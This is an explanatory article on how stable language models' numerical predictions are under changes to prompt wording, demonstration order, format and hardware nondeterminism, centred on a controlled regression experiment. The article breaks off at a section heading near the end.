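# How stable are the numbers language models predict? The effects of prompt wording, number of examples and example order

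## How a language model predicts a number, and how its stability is measured

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. Developers build one by training a neural network on a very large body of text, which sets the billions of numerical values, called weights, that determine what the model writes. People mostly use these models for language, but they also ask them for numbers, such as the price of a house, a laboratory measurement, or the probability that a candidate wins an election. The model's answer can change when someone rewords the question or reorders the examples given with it, even though the facts are the same. Measuring this instability takes care because "stability" can refer to several different properties, and a model can have one without another.

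### From prompt to number

The text that a user sends to a model is the prompt. A short prompt for predicting a house price might read:

> A house of 80 square metres sold for 240,000. A house of 100 square metres sold for 310,000. A house of 150 square metres sold for 440,000. A house of 120 square metres sold for

The three complete sentences are demonstrations, which are examples that give both the input and the correct output. The last sentence lacks its output, and the model's continuation is the prediction. Researchers call this in-context learning, in which the model predicts from the demonstrations in the prompt and its weights don't change. The alternative is fine-tuning, in which a developer changes the weights by training the model further on, say, several thousand sales. The developer can then ask about a new house without giving any demonstrations.

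A model reads and writes in tokens, which are short strings of characters such as a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark, or one or more digits. *Robustness is Important* (Liu, Yang and Adomavicius, 2025) gives the example of 0.1875, which OpenAI's GPT-4o writes as four tokens: "0", ".", "187" and "5". At each step the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the program running the model converts these scores into probabilities. A token with logit z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token, and a high one spreads it over more tokens. The program then draws a token at random using these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next token. Greedy decoding, which users request by setting the temperature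 to 0, always takes the most probable token instead of drawing one at random.

Suppose that after "sold for" the model gives the token "360" a probability of 41% and "350" a probability of 39%. Greedy decoding picks "360", the remaining tokens fill in the zeros, and the prediction is 360,000. If a change to the prompt moves two percentage points from "360" to "350", that small shift lowers the prediction by 10,000, to 350,000. The program does not take the distance between the two prices into account at any step.

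Linear regression, the standard statistical method for a task like this, fits a line, price = a + b × area. The least-squares formula for the slope b divides one sum over the sales by another. To get the numerator, we multiply each sale's deviation from the average area by its deviation from the average price, then add up the products. The denominator is the sum of the squared deviations in area. For the three sales above, the averages are 110 square metres and 330,000, the slope is about 2,808 per square metre, and the line predicts 358,077 for a house of 120 square metres. The order of the terms doesn't affect a sum, so shuffling the sales doesn't change the prediction. Calling the variable "size" instead of "area" doesn't change it either, because the formula doesn't use names. A language model's prediction is not guaranteed to stay the same under these changes, because its input includes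 every token and its position.

### Accuracy, repeatability and invariance

Accuracy is closeness to the true value. A model is repeatable if it gives the same answer when it receives the same prompt again. It is invariant if its answer also stays the same when the same data and question are presented differently, for instance with the demonstrations in another order or "m²" in place of "square metres". Such changes are task-irrelevant, meaning that someone who knew how to solve the problem would ignore them.

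A program that answers 300,000 for every house is perfectly repeatable and invariant, but very inaccurate. A model that always returns 360,000 for one order of the demonstrations and 350,000 for another is repeatable but not invariant. Single answers cannot be invariant without being repeatable, because answers that vary when nothing in the prompt changes will also vary across presentations. The average over many answers might still hold steady.

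Telling the two kinds of variation apart requires running each wording more than once. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash on H5N1* (2026) put 15 questions about bird flu to each of the two models 30 times, then put five variants of each question to them, also 30 times each, for 5,400 responses in all. The paper calls agreement across variants "reproducibility", but other papers use that term for identical output from identical input, so readers who compare studies need to check the definition.

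### Measures of error and measures of movement

The usual measure of accuracy for numerical predictions is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between predicted and true values. One way to measure stability is to see how much the MAE changes when the presentation does. Liu and colleagues define sensitivity as the difference between the MAE before and after the change, expressed as a percentage of the MAE before it.

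A small example shows the weakness of that measure. Two cases both have a true value of 10. Prompt A gives predictions of 9 and 12, and prompt B, a rewording of A, gives 12 and 9.

| | True value | Prompt A | Prompt B | Error under A | Error under B | Change in prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 10 | 9 | 12 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Case 2 | 10 | 12 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Average | 10 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

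The MAE is 1.5 under both prompts, so its percentage change is zero, but each prediction changed by 3, twice the average error. The last column shows this per-case change, which is the absolute difference between the two predictions for the same case. It is more informative than the change in MAE for anyone who has to act on a single prediction.

For any one case, the absolute errors under A and B can differ by at most the distance between the two predictions, so the change in MAE cannot exceed the average per-case change in prediction. A large change in MAE therefore means that predictions changed, but a small one can occur either because predictions barely changed or because they changed a lot and the effects on error cancelled out.

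When the output is a category, researchers generally report a flip rate, which is the share of cases whose predicted category changes. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026), a study of models that assign ordered labels, counts a flip whether or not the change improves accuracy, and reports the flip rate next to the MAE. A flip rate can also summarise numerical predictions once a threshold is applied to them. If a buyer in the example proceeds only when the prediction is above 10, both decisions flip between prompt A and prompt B, but neither flips if the threshold is 8.

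Flip rates from different studies are hard to compare because many studies count a case as flipped if any one of several alternative presentations changes the answer. If each alternative has an independent 5% chance of changing the answer, the same model will have a flip rate of about 5% when tested with one alternative and about 23% when tested with five.

Another common summary is the standard deviation across prompts, which can be calculated in two ways. The first measures the spread of the model's overall scores under the different prompts, which is zero in the example. The second measures the spread of the predictions for a single case, which is 1.5 for both cases in the example. Published work on prompt wording mostly reports the spread of scores, which, like the MAE, can miss changes in individual predictions.

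A model can lose most of its preference for certain answer positions and still change many of its answers when the options are reordered. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) reordered the options in multiple-choice questions and measured the flip rate, which is the share of answers that change with the order. It compared this with how much a model's success at finding the correct answer varies with that answer's position. For one Llama model, this variation fell from 5.56 to 0.81 between two ways of asking, while the flip rate fell only from 54.74% to 53.25%.

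### Subtracting run-to-run noise

Suppose a researcher reverses the order of the demonstrations in the house-price prompt and the answer drops from 360,000 to 350,000. Sending the original prompt again might have produced the same drop. Until the researcher measures this run-to-run noise, the drop is not evidence that the order matters.

Liu and colleagues, whose controlled experiment at the University of Minnesota is described in the next section, accounted for random variation between runs by running every setting twice without any change. For each test case, they computed the difference between the two identical runs and the difference between the original run and a run with a task-irrelevant change, then tested whether the second difference was larger on average. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026), an audit of models that process both text and images, subtracts the flip rate measured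 across six runs in the standard order from the flip rate under reordering. The result estimates how much instability the ordering adds overall, but it cannot identify which individual flips were noise, and it can be negative when noise dominates.

When the output is a number and the run-to-run noise is independent of the effect of a prompt change, their variances add, so the noise should be subtracted using squared differences. Suppose the root-mean-square difference is 3 between two runs of the same prompt and 5 between runs of two different prompts. The effect of the change is then √(25 − 9) = 4. Subtracting 3 from 5 would give 2, half the correct value.

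The noise is often too large to ignore. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured the share of distinct outputs from GPT-4o-mini at temperature 0. The share averaged 0.24 when the prompt was repeated exactly and 0.57 when it was altered slightly. A study without the exact repeats would have attributed all of the 0.57 to the alterations. These were free-text answers, where any difference in phrasing counts, so the share may be lower for plain numbers.

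Two runs also give only a rough estimate of the noise. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), a study of how to choose a model for each request, found that correctness flipped on 5.37% of items between two runs of the same test. The number of flips per model ranged from 0 for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 32 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The study's margin was 5.78% of items, just above the flip rate, and a third run could have reversed their order.

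### Why the same prompt can give different numbers

Identical prompts often produce different numbers on a shared server, even with greedy decoding, which removes the random draw. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to the open-weight model Qwen3-235B at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different completions. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens and first differed at Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

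The cause is the way computers add. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after every operation, so the order of a sum affects its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch and splits up the sums differently depending on the batch's size. The last digits of a model's logits therefore depend on how busy the server is. *LLM-42* (2026) traces the variation to the same cause.

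The evidence favours batching as the reason repeated runs differ, although some earlier explanations put more weight on chance. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, point to parallel threads on a graphics processor (GPU) that may add numbers in a varying order, and Liu and colleagues suggest that services break exact ties between tokens at random. But when Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit. When the company switched to routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 completions about Feynman were identical too. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, tested the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B over 32,640 token choices and found that repeating each text on its own changed none of them, while placing the same texts in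 batches of 32 changed 62.

All 62 changes occurred where the top two logits were within 0.05 of each other, which was true of only 4.3% of the choices. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the token "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, but "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. The same rounding errors occur when a computer runs linear regression, where they affect only the last digits of the answer, but in a language model they can determine whether the price begins with "360" or "350".

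How often batching changes a model's choice depends heavily on the format in which the hardware stores numbers. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared three formats on the same 32,640 choices. Batching flipped 320 of them in bfloat16 (a 16-bit format commonly used to run models), 45 in the more precise float16, and none in 32-bit arithmetic.

At a flip rate of 0.19% per token (62 in 32,640), the chance of at least one flip in a bare four-token number is under 1%. Many current models, however, write a long chain of reasoning before the number. Over 1,000 tokens, the chance would be about 85% if flips were independent, and all the text after the first flip can differ. Yuan and colleagues ran four models under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, always with greedy decoding. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, the accuracy of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B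 had a standard deviation across the 12 set-ups of 9.15 percentage points in bfloat16 and zero in 32-bit arithmetic. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which does not produce long reasoning, the standard deviation in bfloat16 was 1.71 points.

Those experiments used small models on hardware that the researchers controlled. The best recent evidence for commercial services comes from *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (Suzuki, 2026). In October 2026, Suzuki sent 70 prompts to seven models, each through two routes, five times a day on two days. Every prompt asked whether a device's documents met a given requirement. None of the 14 combinations of model and route returned identical output for every prompt, and in 12 the verdict itself changed at least once. Within a day, the verdict from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra changed on 6 of the 70 prompts through OpenAI's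 own interface and on 10 through Microsoft's Azure. The verdict from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 changed on 11 and 10 prompts through its two routes. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdict all day on every prompt, but its verdict on one or two prompts changed the next day.

Suzuki works for a company that sells a deterministic alternative. The outputs were verdicts with supporting quotations, so the rates do not transfer directly to predicted prices. As a useful check, Suzuki ran the open-weight model Gemma 4 31B on a server set up to ignore batch size, and its output was byte-identical in all 700 runs. With that setting off and eight senders active at once, the output varied on 58 of the 70 prompts and the verdict on 5. Five identical answers are weak evidence of stability because, as Suzuki notes, they rule out only a chance of change above 45% per run.

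Temperature 0 is becoming unavailable. Eight of the 14 combinations rejected the setting. Four more, all Google's, accepted it, but it had no effect. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* documentation likewise states that custom temperature values have no effect on that model. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 rejects the parameter, and *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini does not support it. Much of the older research on stability assumes greedy decoding, which users of these newer models cannot request. Ordinary random sampling may therefore add to the arithmetic noise, and users can measure the total only by repeating runs.

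### How much of the instability comes from scoring

Another objection is that the models are steadier than the published figures suggest, and that the scoring makes them look unstable. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. Conventional scoring follows rigid rules, such as accepting the answer in only one exact form, or ignoring the written answer and comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to the options. A correct answer can therefore be marked wrong because the prompt led the model to phrase it in an unexpected way. Under conventional scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on the science questions of ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. The standard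 deviation fell to about half a percentage point when a second language model judged whether each answer matched the correct one in meaning.

*There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026), a study of newer open-weight models, also found that scoring matters. It tested 12 models on 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 defensible combinations of option order, prompt format and scoring method. Gemma 4 31B scored anywhere from 31% to 89%. The choice between reading the written answer and comparing probabilities had the largest effect. On average, only 31% of answers were correct under both methods, compared with 40% under every prompt format and 60% under every option order, so format and order mattered as well.

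Most of this objection does not apply to plain numbers. There is no list of options whose probabilities an evaluator could compare, and a program can recognise that 360,000 and 360000 are the same. The results of Hua and colleagues are consistent with this. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, they measured similarly low sensitivity to wording with the judging model and with the conventional scorer, which simplified expressions and checked them for equivalence. The rankings of the seven models under different prompts had an average correlation of 0.959 with one method and 0.965 with the other.

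Extracting the number from a model's reply can introduce errors. A program that takes the first number from "A house of 120 square metres would sell for 360,000" will record a price of 120, and one that cannot interpret "360k" may drop the case. If one prompt wording leads the model to answer in full sentences and another leads it to give only a figure, the extraction rule will create a false difference between them. Careful researchers fix the output format, report the share of replies they could not parse, and inspect the raw text behind the largest changes in individual predictions.

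The paper's own data also limit how widely its conclusion applies. People checked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On MATH, GPT-4.1-mini was consistently right or consistently wrong on 68% of the questions; across the six benchmarks, the figure ranged from 52% to 88%. So for roughly a third of the MATH questions, some wordings produced a correct answer and others an incorrect one. The overall score stayed almost level because, as in the worked example, the gains and losses cancelled in the average. Some of those changes may be run-to-run noise, since Hua and colleagues relied on greedy decoding to keep outputs fixed, and it may not have done so completely.

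### The error of generalising from one prompt

Most published accuracy figures come from a single prompt, with a margin of error that reflects only the number of test cases. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024) identify this in *Can We Count on LLMs?* as an instance of the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, which the psychologist Herbert Clark described in 1973. The fallacy is to treat a choice that affects the outcome as though it made no difference. For example, an experimenter who tests people on one set of nouns and one set of verbs may find a reliable difference between the sets and report it as a fact about nouns and verbs in general, when another experimenter using different words may find the reverse just as reliably.

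Ball, Chen and Herley gave GPT-4 lists made up of the words "mango" and "peach" and asked how often "mango" appeared. They used two wordings, one with the question before the list and one with it after. On 500 random 15-word lists for each wording, GPT-4 was right 61.2% of the time when the question came first and 88.6% when it came last. The standard formula gives the first figure a margin of about 4 percentage points either way, but moving the question changed accuracy by 27 points. Ball and colleagues call the conventional margin only a lower bound on the uncertainty, because it accounts only for variation in the choice of lists. GPT-4 is long superseded, and a current model would probably count such lists correctly, but the formula leaves out the effect of wording whatever the model.

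When a language model predicts house prices, testing one prompt on N houses gives an estimate of its error. Part of the variance of that estimate comes from the choice of houses and shrinks in proportion to 1/N. The rest comes from the prompt's wording and does not shrink as N grows. Testing on 10,000 houses instead of 1,000 therefore narrows the reported margin of error but does not reduce the variance from wording. Reducing that variance requires testing several prompts that resemble a fair sample of the wordings people would use.

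## The same data presented in different ways: a controlled experiment

Testing a model's stability on real data, such as house prices or laboratory results, presents two problems. The model may have seen the data during training, and the wording may carry real information, so the model may have good reason to change its answer when the wording changes. Liu and colleagues avoided both problems by generating numbers from a formula and presenting them in several ways that left the data unchanged. They found that renaming the variables changed one model's average error by 82%, and concluded that language models lack the basic robustness required of a tool for fitting data. Their measurements are strong evidence that presentation alone changed the predictions, but much weaker evidence of how large such changes usually are, especially in newer models.

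### The task and the models

Each case in the experiment has ten input variables, X₁ to X₁₀, and a target Y:

Y = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + β₁₀X₁₀ + ε

The researchers drew each coefficient β at random between 0 and 1 and kept it fixed. ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. They ran the experiment with normal inputs, which are spread symmetrically around zero, and with exponential inputs, which are always positive and occasionally large. They used 4,000 training cases and 1,000 test cases. They chose a linear formula because it is easy to learn, so any failure would more likely reflect a limitation of the models than the difficulty of the task.

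Because of the noise, even someone who knew all ten coefficients would have a mean absolute error (MAE) of about 0.08. This is the average size of ε, 0.1 × √(2/π) ≈ 0.080.

The researchers mainly tested OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, either giving it 10, 20 or 500 demonstrations in the prompt or fine-tuning it on all 4,000 training cases. In the prompt, they named the variables X0 to X9, wrote each demonstration as a sentence beginning "A data point has X0", and instructed the model to output only the target number. They set the temperature to 0. They excluded the case where a model writes and runs a regression program because they wanted to study the model's own predictions, which people already use for tasks such as estimating property prices and forecasting time series.

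| Method | Cases used | MAE, normal inputs | MAE, exponential inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicting the average | 4,000 | 1.533 | 1.587 |
| Linear regression | 4,000 | 0.079 | 0.079 |
| Random forest | 4,000 | 0.484 | 0.485 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 10 | 0.925 | 0.875 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 20 | 0.928 | 0.772 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 500 | 0.932 | 0.783 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 4,000 | 0.122 | 0.131 |

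The prompted model did better than always predicting the average, but its error remained far above the lowest achievable level, and 500 demonstrations helped no more than 20 did. Fine-tuning brought its error close to that of linear regression.

### Five changes that should make no difference

The researchers then changed the presentation in five ways, one at a time:

- **Variable names:** "X0", "X1" and so on became "First_Variable", "Second_Variable" and so on.
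- **Variable order:** the ten variables appeared in a shuffled order, the same in every case.
- **Digits:** they rounded every value from 15 decimal places to 10.
- **Format:** JSON, a computer format of paired labels and values, replaced the sentences.
- **Row order:** they reversed the demonstrations. For the fine-tuned model they changed the random seed, which alters the order of the training cases.

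None of these should matter. Rounding comes closest to altering the data, but it changes each input by at most 0.00000000005. Every coefficient is below 1, so the correct answer changes by at most ten times that.

The table gives the sensitivity of GPT-4o-mini with normal inputs, as a percentage change in MAE.

| Change | 10 demonstrations | 20 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
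| Variable names | 26.1% | 28.0% | 29.5% | 2.2% |
| Variable order | 3.5% | 0.08% | 11.7% | 0.07% |
| Digits | 1.6% | 5.7% | 0.3% | 0.07% |
| Format | 5.7% | 7.9% | 5.8% | 23.8% |
| Row order | 34.0% | 25.9% | 9.8% | 5.1% |

The effects were largest with exponential inputs. Renaming the variables changed the MAE by 82.06% with 10 demonstrations, 39.68% with 20 and 5.76% with 500. Reversing the demonstrations changed it by 69.19%, 32.05% and 1.95%, respectively.

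These percentages are absolute values, so the 82% change could in principle be an improvement. That is very unlikely, because the MAE would have had to fall to 0.16, close to what the model achieved after fine-tuning on 4,000 cases. If the MAE rose instead, it reached 1.59, the same as always predicting the average. For row order, Liu and colleagues report the MAE itself, which rose from 0.875 to 1.480. This cut the model's advantage over always predicting the average from 0.71 to 0.11.

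The percentages also have different bases. The 23.8% for format in the fine-tuned model amounts to 0.029 in units of the target, while the 5.7% for the same change with 10 demonstrations amounts to 0.053. Fine-tuning therefore made the model's average error steadier as well as smaller, though this is harder to see from the percentages.

The other results follow no simple pattern. More demonstrations reduced the effect of row order with both kinds of input, but they reduced the effect of variable names only with exponential inputs. The effect of variable order was largest with 500 demonstrations for both kinds of input.

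Meta's open-weight model Llama-3-8B-instruct was considerably steadier than GPT-4o-mini. Liu and colleagues report its results for exponential inputs, where its MAE was 0.791 with 10 demonstrations and 0.676 with 20, both better than GPT-4o-mini's. Its sensitivity ranged from 0.64% to 9.75% across the five changes. Renaming the variables, which had a drastic effect on GPT-4o-mini, changed Llama's MAE by 2.82% and 0.80%. The two models also received the demonstrations in different layouts, so the difference in stability could come from the layout as much as from the model. GPT-4o-mini received a list of sentences, while Llama received a series of earlier exchanges in a conversation, each ending with the correct number.

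### Comparison with repeated runs and random forests

Run-to-run noise cannot explain all of these changes. In the previous section's test, changing the presentation moved GPT-4o-mini's individual predictions more than repeating the run did, at the 0.001 significance level, in all but two settings. The exceptions were renaming the variables (p = 0.036) and rounding (p = 0.064), both for the fine-tuned model with normal inputs. Repeating a run with Llama reproduced every prediction exactly, so any difference must come from the presentation.

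The tests also detected changes that the MAE did not show. With 20 demonstrations and normal inputs, shuffling the variables changed GPT-4o-mini's MAE of 0.928 by only 0.08%, yet individual predictions moved significantly more than noise would explain. For the fine-tuned model, shuffling the variables and rounding the digits each changed the MAE by 0.07%, but only shuffling had an effect on individual predictions that was significant at the 0.001 level.

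However, a significance test on 1,000 cases can detect a very small average effect, so the p-values show that presentation mattered but not how much a typical prediction changed.

Random forests aren't perfectly invariant either. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each fitted to a random sample of the training cases. If someone shuffles the cases, each tree gets a different sample and the forest's prediction shifts slightly. Linear regression has no such random step. Liu and colleagues report that the five changes either don't affect established methods at all or affect them only to a minor degree, which this built-in randomness explains. Shuffling the data therefore changes a random forest's predictions about as much as changing its random seed does, whereas it changed GPT-4o-mini's predictions more than rerunning the model did.

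### Telling the model that order does not matter

An obvious remedy is to tell the model to ignore the order. Liu and colleagues reversed the demonstrations and added the sentence "The presented K examples above are not in any particular order", where K was the number of demonstrations. These are the resulting MAEs for GPT-4o-mini with exponential inputs.

| Prompt | 10 demonstrations | 20 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
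|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 0.875 | 0.772 | 0.783 |
| Reversed order | 1.480 | 1.019 | 0.798 |
| Reversed order with the instruction | 1.260 | 0.950 | 0.853 |

With 10 and 20 demonstrations, the instruction reversed about a third of the increase in error. With 500, the error differed more from the original than it had without the instruction. Liu and colleagues conclude that prompt engineering alone cannot solve the problem.

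The experiment is too limited to support that. It tests a single sentence and lacks a fourth condition, the original order with the instruction. Adding any sentence to the prompt may shift predictions, whatever the order. The 0.853 with 500 demonstrations might mean that the instruction made the model more sensitive to order, or that it raised the error equally for both orders, and the missing condition would be needed to distinguish the two. The experiment does show that telling the model the order was irrelevant did not restore the original accuracy.

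### Where the model's attention goes

Because Llama's weights are public, Liu and colleagues could examine its internal calculations for a cause. When a language model produces a token, it gives each earlier token an attention score, which determines how much that token contributes to the calculation. Llama-3-8B computes 32 sets of these scores in parallel, and they averaged the sets. For each demonstration, they added up the scores that its tokens received and averaged the total over the tokens of the predicted number. They did the same for each variable's name and each variable's values.

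All three distributions were U-shaped. The first and last demonstrations received more attention than those in the middle. Within each demonstration, the names and values near the beginning and end also received more attention. The pattern held with 20 different demonstrations. Most tellingly, when the researchers shuffled the variables, the extra attention went to whichever variables were now at the ends. A sound method may give some cases more influence than others, as linear regression does with extreme values, but that influence should depend on the values, not their position.

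Liu and colleagues call this a plausible explanation for the instability, but it is plausible only for changes of order. Renaming the variables or rounding the digits alters every demonstration in the same way and leaves them all in the same positions, yet renaming had the largest effect with GPT-4o-mini. The researchers also measured attention only in Llama, the steadier of the two language models, because OpenAI does not publish GPT-4o-mini's weights. They did not alter the attention scores, so they could not check whether more even attention would make the predictions more stable.

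### A model built for tables

TabPFN is a foundation model trained specifically to predict from tables, and it applies attention along both rows and columns. It does not use variable names and accepts only one data format, so Liu and colleagues could test only three changes: variable order, digits and row order. The model runs quickly on local hardware, which let them repeat the experiment on 100 simulated datasets.

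With all 4,000 training cases, TabPFN was more accurate than even the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini. It was also far less sensitive to how the data were presented than the prompted models, though more sensitive than random forests. Two versions of the paper give slightly different averages for this sensitivity, from 0.67% to 3.34% in one and from 0.20% to 3.04% in the other. In the version with the lower figures, shuffling the variables changed the MAE by 2.83% with 10 demonstrations and 0.75% with 4,000, while shuffling the rows changed it by 0.76% and 0.20%. Repeated runs gave identical predictions, so these changes were not random variation between runs.

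From this, Liu and colleagues infer that robustness can be partly engineered into a specialised model but "generally cannot be guaranteed". A later study of the same model, *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), contradicts them at least partly. It traced TabPFN's sensitivity to column order to one set of weights that encodes each column's position. TabPFN processes columns in pairs. When the researchers set those weights to zero, swapping the two columns of a pair or reordering the pairs had no effect on the model's predictions, and its accuracy on their benchmark did not change. They also report that users can switch off the component that marks each row without reducing performance. Another tabular model, Mitra, has no information about column position, and shuffling the rows or columns left at least 99.5% of its predicted categories the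 same.

The guarantee for TabPFN falls short of full invariance because it doesn't cover moving a column from one pair to another. But it shows that the remaining sensitivity came from a design choice that could be removed. A general-purpose language model can't use the same fix because it needs each token's position to read a sentence, so the claim about those models still holds.

### Was the model unstable because it had not learned the task?

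With 10 demonstrations, GPT-4o-mini's MAE was about 0.9, compared with 0.08 for linear regression. One could object that the model was just guessing, and that anything in the prompt can change a guess.

The gap in accuracy is partly due to the amount of data, since linear regression had 4,000 cases and the language model had ten. The formula has ten unknown coefficients, and a forecaster who doesn't know that it lacks a constant term must estimate eleven numbers, which ten cases cannot determine. With 10 demonstrations, TabPFN's MAE was about 1.05, worse than that of either language model.

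But TabPFN's result also weakens the sceptic's argument. TabPFN had as little information about the task as GPT-4o-mini, yet reversing the demonstrations changed its MAE by less than 1%, compared with 69% for GPT-4o-mini. Scarce data can explain poor predictions, but it doesn't necessarily make them depend on the order of the data.

With 500 demonstrations, TabPFN reached an MAE of about 0.10, while GPT-4o-mini stayed at 0.78 and 0.93. The sceptic has a better case here, because a shortage of data can't explain the prompted model's failure to learn an easy relationship. Anyone who compared it with linear regression would have rejected it as inaccurate before asking whether it was stable. The fine-tuned model is a more relevant test for a user who has made that comparison. Its predictions still changed with how the data was presented, but in most settings its MAE changed by only a few thousandths.

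### One dataset and two models from 2024

The experiments on GPT-4o-mini and Llama used one set of training and test data, with one renaming, one shuffle and one reversal. All 1,000 test cases shared the same demonstrations. The results therefore give a precise estimate of how that renaming affected that prompt, but they don't show what another renaming, or another ten demonstrations, would have done. This is the problem with generalising from one prompt, described in the previous section. The 82% is the largest of many figures, each from a single trial, so a replication would probably find a smaller effect. Only the TabPFN results average over many datasets.

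Both language models date from 2024, and research on their successors has tested parts of the experiment but has not repeated it. The closest test is *Variable names provide priors* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which examined the effect of variable names on predictions by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and two open-weight models. It used 20 real datasets from fields such as engineering and medicine and measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average. With five examples, including the real variable names instead of leaving them out raised the median R² by 0.343. Attaching the same names to the wrong columns removed almost all of that gain. With 100 examples, the gain from correct names was only 0.04.

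So newer models still respond strongly to variable names, but in this case the names carry useful information. An engineer can infer something about how a beam will bend from the name "depth", and Ma and colleagues show that the models use such knowledge. In one set of tasks, two inputs had equal values in every example, so only their names distinguished them. Swapping the names reversed the predicted relationship in 68.6% of 2,500 comparisons. With neutral descriptions, the models favored neither input on average.

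This changes how the Minnesota result applies in practice. "X0" and "First_Variable" are equally uninformative, so a model that treats them differently is making a mistake. But someone who replaces meaningful column headings in real data with codes, perhaps for privacy, removes information, and the prediction should change. It is still unknown whether current models react when one meaningless label replaces another, because Ma and colleagues did not compare two sets of meaningless labels. They also kept the examples in the same order, so their results neither support nor contradict the 69% figure for row order.

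Format may matter less than the Minnesota figures suggest. Ding (2026), in *Is It Still Worth Training a Classical Model*, analysed tests by 126 students, who ran GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 mini on 18 business datasets. Some prompts listed each case as labels and values, and others described it in ordinary sentences. For numerical targets, the median difference in error between the two formats was 0.006, on a scale where always predicting the average scores 1. Because the differences are signed, gains on some datasets would cancel out losses on others. Ding therefore shows that neither format is better in general, which is compatible with a shift of 6% or 8% on one dataset. The error varied more between students who ran the same test under the same instructions, with a standard deviation typically about 15% of its mean.

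In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) rounded inputs to as little as one decimal place and found no effect on the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6, though their tasks had categories as answers. Accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change, as the 0.08% result shows.

### The calculator analogy

Liu and colleagues compare a language model used for prediction to a calculator that gives a different sum when someone enters the same numbers in a different order. They argue that hardly anyone would trust such a calculator, even if the differences were small. Learning from data includes working out what is irrelevant, so in their view a model that fails to do this hasn't properly learned, even if averaging several of its answers would give good predictions.

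The calculator analogy suits the prompted GPT-4o-mini, whose error rose by more than two thirds when the demonstrations were in reverse order, but it is less convincing for TabPFN. Real computers also give slightly different sums when the order changes, as the rounding example in the previous section showed, and people rely on them because the differences are far smaller than the precision they need. A random forest fails the calculator test too, and analysts have used random forests for decades. Unlike a sum, a prediction also has an error of its own. With 4,000 cases, TabPFN's MAE was 0.088, and reversing the rows changed it by about 0.0002, which gives little reason to worry if an error of 0.088 is acceptable.

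That defence is incomplete because the 0.0002 is a change in average error, and individual predictions could have moved by much more. To judge fairly whether the instability is tolerable, we would need to compare the movement in each prediction with the model's usual error and with how large a change would alter the user's decision. For a house valued at 360,000, a shift of 100 is harmless to almost any buyer, while a shift of 10,000 could change whether the bank approves the loan.

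## Prompt wording, format and the way the question is put

Liu and colleagues chose five changes that carried no information, but many of the edits people make to prompts are harder to classify. The predicted number should change if someone adds a fact about the answer, such as "the curve is quadratic", but not if they replace a comma with a semicolon. A study that mixes these two kinds of edit can make a model look unstable when it is responding sensibly.

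Suppose a curve passes through (0, 0) and (1, 1), and someone asks for its height at x = 2. The answer is 2 if the curve is a straight line and 4 if it has the form y = ax². Both fit the two points perfectly, so a hint about the shape decides the answer. A forecaster's "prior" is the weight they give each possible curve before seeing any points. Wording is informative if it gives them a reason to change that prior. A practical test is whether a competent statistician who saw two versions of a prompt would have grounds for answering them differently.

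Language models do respond to informative wording. In *LLM Processes* (2024), Requeima, Bronskill and colleagues gave Meta's Llama-3-70B the same two data points with different descriptions. About half of the predicted values fell below zero when the prompt described the data as daily temperatures in Montreal in January, but the predictions moved above zero when it changed the month to May. In another test, Mixtral-8x7B Instruct predicted American house prices from ten examples. Adding figures such as local income and floor area improved the predictions if the prompt labelled them, but not if it listed bare numbers.

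General instructions that add no facts improve predictions much less than wording that adds facts. In the study of variable names from the previous section, Ma and colleagues also tried a general instruction to treat the names as informative. With five examples, it raised the median R² by only 0.014, a small fraction of the gain from the names themselves.

### True and false hints about a curve

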